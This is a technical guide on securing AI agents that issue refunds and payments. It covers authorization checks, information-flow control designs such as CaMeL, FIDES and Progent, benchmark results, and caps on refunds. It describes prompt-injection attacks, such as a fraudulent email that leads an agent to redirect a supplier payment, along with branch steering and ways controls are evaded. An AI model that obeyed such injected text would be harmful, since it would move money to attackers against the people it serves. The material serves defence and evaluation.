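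- The software must compare the issuer named in a reply with the authorization server it originally chose. This stops a malicious authorization server from tricking it into handing over a code or token that an honest one issued.

A reply may omit the issuer if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for including it, although the protocol's developers expect to require it in a future revision. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says software must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. Short-lived tokens are only a recommendation. According to WorkOS, naming the server has been compulsory since June 2025, but many people still omit both this and the audience check.

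The audience check doesn't separate shops A and B, because both use the same refund server and so their tokens have the same audience. The token needs a separate field for the tenant, unless each shop has its own address on the server. The protocol allows a path in the address to distinguish one MCP server from another, so the audience would then differ between the shops, as long as the server checked the full address.

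The protocol also lets software start with few permissions and ask for more. The refund agent could begin a chat with permission to read orders. When the customer asks for a refund, the server rejects the refund call and lists the missing scope, and the software requests a new token. This is better than granting every permission at the start, but the new request includes the earlier scopes, so the software's authority grows during the conversation. The software should discard the broader token once the refund is complete.

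Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have a confused deputy problem. They connect programs to an outside service and use one fixed identity there for all of them. The outside service can't distinguish a new program from one the user approved earlier, so an attacker's program might obtain a token without the user's consent. MCP therefore requires these servers to ask the user separately about each program that registers automatically.

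The rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server. A refund server could follow all of them and still use one shared payment service account for both shops, which would allow the refund on order 5520.

### Inside a policy enforcement point

The policy enforcement point is where the software applies these permissions to a particular action. For a proposed refund, it goes through six steps.

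1. Collect the inputs. The action, order number and amount come from the model's tool call. The caller, tenant and permissions come from the session and its token.
2. Look up the facts. The code fetches the order's shop and customer from the database.
3. Evaluate the rules. Many systems do this in a separate component called a policy decision point, so that several tools can share the same rules.
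4. Return allow, deny or ask.
5. If the answer is allow, obtain a credential for this refund and call the payment service.
6. Log the inputs, the policy version and the decision, including when the answer is deny.

The rule for shop A could be as short as this:

```
allow if  order.tenant   == session.tenant
     and  order.customer == session.customer
     and  "create refunds" in token.scope
     and  amount <= 100

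ask   if  the first three conditions hold
     and  amount > 100

deny  otherwise
```

The refund on order 5520 fails the first condition. The last line matters because it also covers cases nobody anticipated, such as an order with no tenant recorded.

This rule is attribute-based because it compares properties of the caller, the order and the action. A role-based rule would grant permissions to everyone with a certain job, for example "support agents may issue refunds". Role-based rules are easier to manage, but the one in this example would allow the refund on order 5520, because the agent has the same role in both shops. The attribute-based rule depends on accurate attributes, and Surapani and colleagues warn against relying on attributes that come from the model the rule is supposed to control.

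If several rules apply, the combined decision should be the strictest of the individual ones, in the order deny > ask > allow. If shop A's rule returns allow and the platform's rule returns ask, the result is ask, whichever rule runs first. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) proves for a similar ordering that adding a policy can never turn a denial into permission.

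When the authorization check returns "ask", the refund must wait for a person's approval. In *ElephantBroker*, a call without the required approval never runs, and the agent receives an error message with the reason. The approver needs more than a button marked "Allow this action?". Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it. They also recommend letting the approver allow the operation once, change its arguments, narrow the permission or refuse.

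The model doesn't handle the payment credential in these steps, because an injected instruction could make it repeat the credential to a customer. The code adds the credential after the decision.

Developers also have to choose where to put the enforcement point. A check next to the model has the most information about the conversation, but another program could bypass it by calling the refund tool through a different route. A check inside the payment service is much harder to bypass, but the service may receive only a credential, an order number and an amount. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places. For a refund, the two most important controls are probably a check in the refund tool, which can compare the order with the customer's session, and a payment credential that works for only one shop.

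### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues turn these ideas into seven requirements, numbered R1 to R7, and rate two existing designs against them. One is an MCP server with OAuth inside a single organisation. The other is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted platform for building agents.

| Requirement | For the refund agent | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Attributability | every refund leads back to the agent, the shop and the customer | partial | substantial |
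| R2. Explicit delegation | a token or similar record lists what the agent may do | substantial | partial |
| R3. Monotonic attenuation | no agent passes on more authority than it has | none | none |
| R4. Aggregation bounds | calls that are harmless separately don't add up to more than the task permits | none | none |
| R5. Temporal validity | authority ends with the task or when somebody withdraws it | substantial | substantial |
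| R6. Runtime enforcement | independent code can refuse each call | substantial | substantial |
| R7. Tamper-resistant audit | nobody can quietly alter the record of who authorized what | partial | substantial |

The ratings come from specifications and official documentation, not from inspecting deployed systems. A Bedrock agent acts under a service role, and the platform can attribute every call to that role but not to the person who asked for it. Bedrock's rating for attributability is therefore substantial rather than complete.

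Surapani and colleagues rate MCP too highly for runtime enforcement, since they write elsewhere in the paper that its authorization rules do not address this requirement. The rating reflects the server's check of the token on every request. That check can show that the agent is allowed to create refunds, but not that a particular refund is for the right order.

They also rated an imagined workflow between two organisations that share no login system, policies or logs, and it met none of the seven. For one agent inside one organisation, they consider R1 and R6 essential, R7 important for compliance, and the others less urgent. A system that serves several shops should also treat R2 as essential, because the software can't keep the shops apart unless the agent's authority specifies which shop granted it.

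### Tests of Aegis and GAAT

Most of the evidence that enforcement points work comes from the people who built them. Aegis extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, scans it for signs of an attack and then applies the operator's policies. It stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. The attacks covered seven categories, including prompt injection and data theft, and the harmless calls were routine operations such as database queries and file reads.

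Forty-eight attacks are a small sample. A system that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48, even if they were chosen at random from real attacks. These attacks were curated, and an attacker who knows how Aegis works can design new ones.

A scan for suspicious text would not flag a refund on order 5520, because an order number and an amount look the same for either shop. Aegis could block the refund only if the operator wrote a tenant rule and supplied the session's tenant. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation that led to the call.

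Aegis's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is probably the most transferable result, because *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a different system, also reports a total delay of a few milliseconds when it checks calls using only its 170 rules. AgentTrust sends ambiguous cases to a language model, which is less predictable than ordinary code.

GAAT, short for Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry, uses telemetry from all the agents in a system to detect violations and then intervenes. The response ranges from an alert to quarantine, which cuts an agent off from its tools. Pathak and Jain tested it on five agents that processed online orders containing personal data from EU citizens. They ran 5,000 synthetic operations, 5% of which contained a deliberate violation, such as unauthorized access or sending data outside the EU. They compared GAAT with four alternatives:

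| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboard only | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar, a policy language from Amazon | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Checks at each agent's boundary | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

GAAT's main advantage over the boundary checks was that it could follow data through several agents. In one example, an order agent sends a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each transfer looks acceptable on its own, so the violation is visible only in the whole route. A similar problem arises when an agent working for shop A asks a second agent to refund an order but doesn't pass on which shop the request came from.

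Pathak and Jain did not give the other systems the data that GAAT used to follow these routes. They also used default settings for the boundary checks, which imitated a product called NeMo Guardrails. The 19.5-percentage-point gap therefore measures how much the extra data helped on violations that GAAT's developers chose. It doesn't establish that GAAT would beat a carefully configured competitor.

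The dashboard's reported 27.1% prevention rate is hard to believe. The paper counts a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished. The dashboard had no automated enforcement and took 15.2 seconds to detect a violation, so it should have prevented none unless a person intervened. The paper doesn't explain the figure, so it isn't reliable evidence of the benefit of monitoring.

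GAAT's median enforcement time of 127 milliseconds is measured from the end of the telemetry span. A span normally ends when the operation it describes ends, so an intervention after that would come too late to stop a refund. The spans may have covered only a preliminary step, but the paper doesn't make this clear. An enforcement point that holds the refund until it has reached a decision avoids the problem.

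The sample for measuring prevention was also smaller than 5,000, because only 250 of the operations contained a violation. GAAT missed about four of those. In a second test on 12,000 recorded traces, the paper reports 99.7% prevention and about 37 escapes. But 37 is 0.3% of all 12,000 traces, so the 99.7% appears to include traces with no violation to prevent. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, as in the first test, the prevention rate would have been about 94%.

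### What NIST and the standards bodies have not settled

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed agent identity in a 2026 concept paper from its cybersecurity centre. According to Surapani and colleagues, the paper says that companies did not design their audit systems for agents that delegate to other agents. It lists authentication, governance and non-repudiation (being able to prove who authorized an action, so that they can't credibly deny it) as gaps. A concept paper only describes a problem and possible work on it, so shop A doesn't yet have a NIST standard for agent identity to follow.

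The technical standards are also unfinished. MCP's rules build on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in August 2026. The broadest proposal, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, covers identity, delegation and audit. As of that month, it was an individual submission, and no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, had adopted it.

The hardest open question is how to turn a request in ordinary language into permissions that software can check. "Refund up to €40 on order 7731" is easy to express in a token, but "sort out my delivery problem" could involve a refund, a replacement or a complaint to the courier. If a model translates the request into permissions, an injected instruction could influence the translation. Shop A can avoid most of this difficulty by offering a short list of tasks with fixed permissions, which a general-purpose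 assistant can't do.

Withdrawing authority across organisations is also unsolved. If the courier runs the delivery agent and the customer cancels his request, shop A can revoke its own tokens immediately, but the shop has no standard way to make the courier's agent stop work, delete what it has already read or cancel requests it has passed on to others.

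## Restricting actions by task and by the source of data

Authorization checks whether a caller may take an action, so it can allow an action that somebody other than the caller prompted. Suppose shop A also uses the agent in its office, and an employee asks it to pay this week's supplier invoices. A fraudster has sent the shop an email that seems to come from its packaging supplier, with an invoice for €1,200 and a note that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The agent reads the email and proposes two tool calls, one to change the supplier's payout account and one to pay €1,200 into the new account.

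Both calls pass the earlier checks. The account number is well formed, and comparing it with the old one can't expose the fraud, because a genuine change would also produce a different number. The employee works for shop A and has permission to pay suppliers and change their accounts. But she only asked for the payment. The request to change the account came from the fraudster, who has no permissions.

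Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs for such cases. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. Here the delegation graph shows that the employee may change the account, and the provenance graph shows that the new number came from an email anybody could have sent. The software needs both graphs to decide whether to allow the tool call.

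The shop could instead scan its emails for injected instructions, but honest suppliers write much the same sentence when they change banks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that detectors and other heuristic defences offer no formal guarantee and that attackers can adapt to them.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s that attaches labels to data, combines the labels when a program combines the data, and tests them before an effect. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a value. A confidentiality label records who may read it. For the supplier's invoice, the labels might be:

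| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | trusted | accounts staff |
| The supplier's account on file | trusted | accounts staff, the supplier |
| The email and its account number | untrusted | accounts staff, the supplier |
| The shop's list of all suppliers' prices | trusted | accounts staff, purchasing staff |

"Trusted" means only that no outsider could have written or altered the value. An email from the real supplier would also be untrusted, even if it were entirely true.

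When a program combines two values, the result is trusted only if both values were. Only people who may read both values may read the result:

$$\text{readers}(x \text{ with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If the agent summarizes the email and the price list, only accounts staff may read the summary. The agent can't send it to the supplier, because he would learn what the shop pays his competitors.

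The code tests the labels just before a tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic rules. A consequential action may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and a message may go out only if every recipient may read everything in it. For payments, the most important consequence is that an untrusted value may not choose the destination. In the supplier case, the rule works like this:

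1. The code fetches the email and labels its text untrusted.
2. A model copies out the account number. The copy is also untrusted, even if the email claims that the bank has verified the account.
3. The agent proposes changing the payout account to this number. The code finds an untrusted destination and refuses.
4. The agent proposes paying the account on file. This destination is trusted, because an employee entered it when the shop first hired the supplier.

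The amount needs the same care. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample rule that blocks a payment if its recipient or amount is tainted, meaning derived from an untrusted source. This rule would also stop the payment in step 4 if the €1,200 came from the email. The shop could take the amount from its own purchase order instead.

If the supplier really has changed banks, the employee can phone the number on file and type in the new account herself. The system then treats the account as trusted because she vouched for it. Security researchers call deliberately raising the trust level of data in this way "endorsement".

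Language models complicate the second step, combining labels. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything in the input. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, all its later tool calls are untrusted, including the legitimate payment to the account on file. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

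### CaMeL: planning before reading

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.

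The privileged model might write this plan for the invoice, before anyone has opened the email:

```
email   = latest_email(supplier=12)
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract account and amount", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The plan contains no call to change the payout account because the employee didn't ask for one, and nothing in the email can add one. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. That is still dangerous here because the variable contains the fraudster's account number.

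CaMeL therefore also records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels and returns allow or deny. With a policy against untrusted destinations, the last line of the plan fails. A plan that takes the account and amount from the shop's records would pass:

```
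order = open_order(supplier=12)
pay(account=account_on_file(supplier=12), amount=order.amount,
    reference=invoice.number)
```

The reference may still come from the email, because a false reference can't redirect the money.

CaMeL treats the user's request, the privileged model, the interpreter and the output of some tools as trusted. If these are sound, untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or put a value anywhere the policies forbid. The limit on values holds only if the policies are right and the sources are labelled correctly.

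Untrusted text can still influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. If a plan pays overdue invoices immediately and holds the others until Friday, a fraudster can get paid sooner by writing "overdue" on an invoice. Every step was in the original plan, so the interpreter allows the payment.

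Planning without seeing the data is also difficult, because the privileged model needs information about its structure in advance, such as that an invoice has a field called "amount". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that tool descriptions in two benchmarks didn't specify what the tools return, so the researchers had to add this information to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

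A request such as "read this file and follow its instructions" is harder to handle, because the plan can't list instructions that nobody has read yet. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two trials, run with the policy checks switched off, in which CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. This gave the file's author control of the tools again.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text in variables

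FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time. After each tool call, the software compares the result's label with the conversation's label. If adding the result would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model receives trusted results in full and can adjust its plan to them.

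The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model about its contents. It can also inspect the variable directly, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policies may block later actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, identifies this choice as the main difference from CaMeL. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

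FIDES can also limit how much an untrusted answer may contain. For the supplier's email, the steps could be:

1. The agent fetches the email, and the software hides the text in a variable.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model whether the email requests a change of account. Constrained decoding restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The agent inspects the answer, which is "yes".
4. The agent creates a task for an employee to phone the supplier.

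The answer is still untrusted, since the fraudster could have influenced it. But he controls only one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction or an account number. A policy can therefore let the agent act on the answer. The worst he can do is cause an unnecessary phone call or prevent a useful one.

FIDES treats the user's messages, the system's configuration, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted, and its labels are assumed to be correct. Under these conditions, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to a place where an outsider can see it. The proof doesn't cover indirect leaks. For example, if the agent contacts a supplier only when the supplier's quote is below a secret limit, a supplier who is contacted can infer something about the limit.

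The policy that Costa and colleagues tested for payments is weaker than the rule against untrusted destinations because it checks whether the planning model made the call in a trusted context but ignores the labels of the arguments. Under this policy, the agent could pay the fraudster by passing the hidden account number to the payment tool without reading it. The paper also describes a stricter check for messages, in which the recipient must be trusted too but the text need not be. Shop A would need this stricter check for payments.

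### Progent: permissions for one task

Progent restricts what the agent may do without tracking where data came from. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and arguments. For "pay this week's supplier invoices", the rules could be:

```
allow read_emails   when folder == "invoices"
allow pay_supplier  when account in [accounts on file]
                    and amount <= 2000
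```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the agent can't change the payout account. The employee has permission to do that, but this task doesn't need it.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the list of tools. Its input at this stage contains no emails. During the task, the model may propose changes to the rules, for example after finding the order an invoice belongs to. This is risky because the model is now reading untrusted text, and the fraudster's email might cause it to add a rule that allows changing the payout account.

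Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be satisfied. The solver checks whether the new policy *P*′ would allow any call that the old policy *P* did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, Progent applies a change automatically only when:

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. Lowering the payment limit to €1,200 would go through automatically, but adding the account-change tool would not.

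Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning the set of permitted actions can't grow without approval. It assumes that the user's request is honest, that the initial policy is suitably narrow and that the approver makes sensible decisions. If the initial policy allowed payments to any account, Progent would allow a payment to the fraudster's account, because it has no record that the account number came from an email.

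### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all three designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. It also has 629 security tests, which inject an instruction into the data the agent reads during a task. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many injected instructions it carries out.

| Design | Tested by | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
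|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 | not tested |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50% | 0, after manual review |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | o1 | 61% | not reported |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | about the same as without Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |

These rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the models, policies and scoring differ. The FIDES percentages are simple averages over the four environments. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand and discounted three that the benchmark counted against FIDES, partly because the benchmark counts some blocked calls as successful attacks. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that tried to steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

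CaMeL's score also depends heavily on the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 49 in the test by Nikolaou and colleagues. In the *SecureClaw* test, Progent completed 59 tasks but let through at least 20 attacks. The researchers ran both systems through adapters and were presenting a rival system of their own. That system also completed 59 tasks and let through 20 fewer attacks than Progent.

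The FIDES experiments give the clearest measure of what security costs, because Costa and colleagues ran the same models with and without protection:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

Adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent roughly halved the share of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss, and the stronger model recovered more because it used the variables better. But even a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues count failures on these tasks as intended. Paying an invoice from an email is very similar, so shop A should expect a loss of this kind.

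Hiding untrusted text wasn't enough by itself. Without policy checks, FIDES still carried out 21 injected instructions, compared with 152 for the ordinary agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar result for CaMeL with the model MiMo-v2.5. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded with the policies off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate while automatically approving every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the protection came from the rules that the language model wrote, so the figure doesn't measure Progent's main guarantee. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and careful human review of every expansion reduced them to zero. Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewers were security-conscious, and busy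 office staff might approve more than they should.

Newer designs may restrict actions with fewer drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design that enforces similar restrictions through a programming language's type system, which rejects any program that breaks them. The design completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with the same models and blocked every attack but one. *The LLMbda Calculus* claims that its system, Randori, achieves nearly perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. Both results come from the systems' developers.

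AgentDojo is also an easy test in some ways. Its developers describe their attacks as relatively simple. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which plans have to change during the task and some third-party instructions are helpful. A system that either ignored or obeyed every outside instruction would probably do badly on it.

### Wrong labels and wrong policies

All of these guarantees depend on someone writing correct labels or policies. This was easier in the FIDES tests than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would appear. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. Shop A doesn't know which fields attackers will target. If an employee copied a supplier's account number from a fraudulent email last year, the shop's database would now treat that number as trusted.

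According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the agent saves the fraudster's account number in its long-term memory on Monday, it could read the number on Tuesday with no label showing that it came from an email. *MemLineage* proposes storing the label with the memory so that it carries over to later sessions.

Progent has the corresponding problem with rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen the restrictions. Shi and colleagues can answer that the solver will detect any loosening, but it can't detect that the initial policy was too broad or that an approver was careless. They concede that user mistakes can defeat the guarantee. As a partial remedy, they propose permanent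 rules that no task policy can override. Shop A could use one to forbid the agent to change payout accounts.

Nikolaou and colleagues' program, CaMeLoT, checks a CaMeL plan for errors before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as "confirm a new account by phone before paying into it". If a plan breaks a rule, the program returns the sequence of steps that broke it so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a prepared test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, and the test doesn't show how often ordinary plans contain such errors.

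### Blocked work and spreading labels

The rule against untrusted destinations also stops an honest supplier from updating its bank details by email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general objection that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation or disclose selected private information. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that its system retained at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models on a computer-use test.

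The usual response to a blocked action is to ask a person, but an agent that asks constantly saves little work, so several designs are meant to ask less often. Progent needed approval for only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests. *APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that shows the labels and policies to the planning model so that it can look for a plan that won't be blocked. *APPA* itself searches for a permitted way forward after an action is blocked, using steps the organisation has registered in advance. In the supplier example, these steps could be the phone call and an employee's confirmation.

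Labels also tend to spread, a problem researchers call label creep. Each time data is combined, the result can be less trusted or open to fewer readers, and the basic rules never reverse this. An agent that has read ten documents, each with a different list of readers, may end up with a summary that it can't show to anyone. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and arrangements. They found that better design reduced the loss of useful work, but no arrangement prevented it completely. They conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax labels.

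Relaxing a label always involves some judgement. FIDES can accept a yes-or-no answer because such an answer can carry only a strictly limited amount of information. Other researchers estimate which parts of the input influenced the output and combine only those labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output contains about its sources. These methods would block legitimate work less often, but a wrong estimate could release the data or allow the action that the label was meant to stop.

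### Harmful actions that every rule permits

A payment can follow all the rules and still be a mistake. Suppose the packaging supplier itself is dishonest and sends an invoice for boxes it never delivered. The account on file is trusted, the amount matches the purchase order, and the employee asked the agent to pay. Neither the labels nor the task policy would stop the payment, but checking that the warehouse received the boxes would.

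The same is true of attacks that influence a choice between permitted options, or that only change text. An email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it to the right person through the right tool. Shi and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from Progent's scope. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require all text to come from trusted sources, but they expect it to block much more of the agent's legitimate work. They also suggest showing the user the untrusted label, so the user could treat the summary with suspicion.

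*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently developed systems fail on some of the same cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document that an attacker has changed. In another, the agent quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation, and AgentDojo counts the quotation as a successful attack. The paper describes such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general. The user did ask for the document's payment or the hotel's reviews, so no label can separate the attacker's wishes from the request.

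CaMeL, FIDES and Progent protect a user from other people's text and assume that the user is honest. Of their assumptions, this is the most important for the refund agent, because the user in shop A's chat is the customer, who may be lying to get a refund. If the software labels his message as trusted, the labels will not block his request for €400 on order 7731. The shop should therefore label the customer's messages as untrusted and take the refund rules from its own configuration. He can still choose which of his orders to ask about, but not where the money goes, which should normally be the card he paid with.

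## Limiting the size and number of permitted actions

Suppose shop A had no hourly or daily cap on refunds. One night the courier's tracking feed breaks and marks every parcel from the shop as lost. The shop refunds lost parcels, so the agent proposes a refund for each customer who writes in. Every refund passes the checks because the customer placed the order, the amount matches what he paid, and the money goes back to the card he used. By morning the shop has refunded 400 people a total of €16,000 for parcels that are still on their way.

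All the permissions were correct, but they applied to one refund at a time, and nothing limited the number of refunds. Effect limits reduce losses like this even when nobody has worked out the cause, because refunds count toward the same limit whether they result from a broken feed, a dishonest customer or a faulty model.

### Limits on amount, rate and total

Shop A has so far required approval for refunds above €100 and capped its daily total at €2,000. For the weeks before Christmas, suppose it sets these limits instead:

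| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per refund | €50 without approval | an extra zero | many small refunds |
| Per order | the amount paid, less earlier refunds | one order refunded again and again | refunds on many orders |
| Per customer | three refunds a week | one person who keeps claiming | one person with many accounts |
| Per hour | 40 refunds | a runaway loop | a slow leak |
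| Per day | €3,000 | a leak that builds up over a day | a small leak that lasts for weeks |

The shop needs several limits because each one alone is easy to get around. With only the €50 limit, a €400 refund could go out as eight refunds of €50 without anyone's approval. The shop should also require approval once the refunds on any order add up to more than €50. OWASP lists this kind of splitting among the warning signs that several agents are working together to evade controls.

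Each tenant needs its own limits. If shops A and B shared one allowance, a wave of returns at shop B could use it up and leave shop A's customers waiting. The company that runs the agent can also set a higher limit on the total across all shops, in case a fault affects them all at once.

OWASP also recommends capping each agent's tool calls, outbound requests and planning steps, with tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content. A cap on calls is cruder than a cap in euros, but it covers actions whose effects nobody has priced.

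Some agents should have a limit of zero on changes and payments. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries needs a read-only database credential and no payment credential.

### A bound on the loss

These limits allow the shop to calculate the most it can lose before anyone reacts. Let *m* be the maximum amount of a refund, *r* the maximum number of refunds per hour, *t* the hours between the first wrong refund and the moment payments stop, and *C* the daily cap. The agent can make at most *rt* refunds in that time, each of at most *m*, and the total can't exceed the cap:

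$$L \le \min(C,\; m \times r \times t)$$

Forty refunds an hour at €50 each would total €6,000 over 3 hours, but the cap limits the shop's loss to €3,000.

The product in the formula falls below €3,000 only when *t* is less than an hour and a half, so noticing the fault after two hours instead of three would not improve the worst case, while halving the cap would halve it. But if legitimate refunds come to €1,400 on a busy day, a cap of €1,500 would sometimes block refunds that customers are owed. The shop can use its log of past refunds to find a cap that it would rarely reach in normal business.

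Limits that reset at fixed times can allow more than intended. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a fault that runs from ten in the evening until nine the next morning can use two days' allowance, or €6,000. If the hourly limit resets on the hour, a three-hour fault can span four clock hours and produce 160 refunds instead of 120. Rolling limits, which count the last 24 hours or the last 60 minutes, avoid both problems.

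The bound covers only refunds that go through the counter, so if an old script can also send money, the bound excludes those payments. It also leaves out bank fees, staff time and the annoyance of customers whom the shop asks to pay for their parcels after all.

The formula doesn't work for data disclosure. A refund has a maximum amount, but a single database query can return the whole customer list. The harm also continues after *t*, because stopping the agent doesn't retrieve copies that other people have already made. The shop can limit the number of records. If each lookup returns one order and the agent may make 40 lookups an hour, it can expose at most 120 orders in three hours. But the number of records doesn't measure how harmful each disclosure is, and one of those orders could contain the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner.

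### Twenty agents and one counter

On busy days, shop A runs 20 copies of the agent. If each copy has its own daily cap of €3,000, the shop could lose €60,000 in a day. Software that starts more copies as demand rises would increase this possible loss without anyone deciding to accept more risk. One cap shared by all the copies would limit the loss to €3,000 a day.

Twenty faulty copies, each issuing 40 refunds of €50 an hour, would use up the shared cap in four and a half minutes. Honest customers would then get no automatic refunds for the rest of the day. The shop can also set a smaller cap for each copy, such as €300, so that one faulty copy can use only a tenth of the shared cap.

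The copies also have to update the total correctly. Suppose the shop has refunded €2,940 today and two copies each propose a €40 refund at the same moment. Each reads €2,940, adds €40, finds that €2,980 is under the cap, and pays, which brings the total to €3,020. If all 20 copies did this with refunds of €50, the total would reach €3,940.

The solution is an atomic counter. An operation is atomic if the database completes it as a whole and no other operation can intervene halfway. The single-step update that prevented two refunds on order 7731 also works for the daily total:

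```
UPDATE daily_refunds
SET total = total + 40
WHERE tenant = :session_tenant AND day = :today
  AND total + 40 <= 3000
```

The first copy raises the total to €2,980, so the condition blocks the second refund. The total must be updated before the refund is paid, because a counter that adds up refunds afterwards can only show that the shop has exceeded its limit. For a rolling limit, the database must add up recent refunds and reserve the new one in a single atomic step.

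A single counter may be too slow for a very large system. Each server can then take a block of, say, €300 from the shared total in one atomic step and spend it locally. The blocks can't add up to more than €3,000, although a server with little traffic may leave some of its block unspent.

### Retries that pay once

Even a correct refund can go out twice if the connection to the payment service drops and the code tries again. If the code doesn't try again and the first request never arrived, the customer doesn't get the refund.

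An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the code creates a key for this refund, such as "refund-7731-1", and saves it.
2. The code sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service stores the key together with the result.
4. After the dropped connection, the code sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already paid, it finds the key and returns the stored result. If the first request never arrived, it pays now.

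Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same idempotency key. A common mistake is to generate a new key each time the code calls the service, which makes the service treat every retry as a new refund. Agents make this mistake more likely, because the model may call the refund tool again after an error message, and the code may treat the second call as a separate refund. The code should check for an unfinished refund on the same items before it creates a key.

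A key built only from the order number and the amount would be too broad. If a customer returned two €15 mugs from one order on different days, the service would treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it. Including the returned item in the key avoids this.

Payment services also eventually delete old keys. A retry after that could pay the refund again, so the code should first check with the service whether the original refund went through. The daily counter should use the same key, or each retry will count another €40 against the allowance even when no money is paid.

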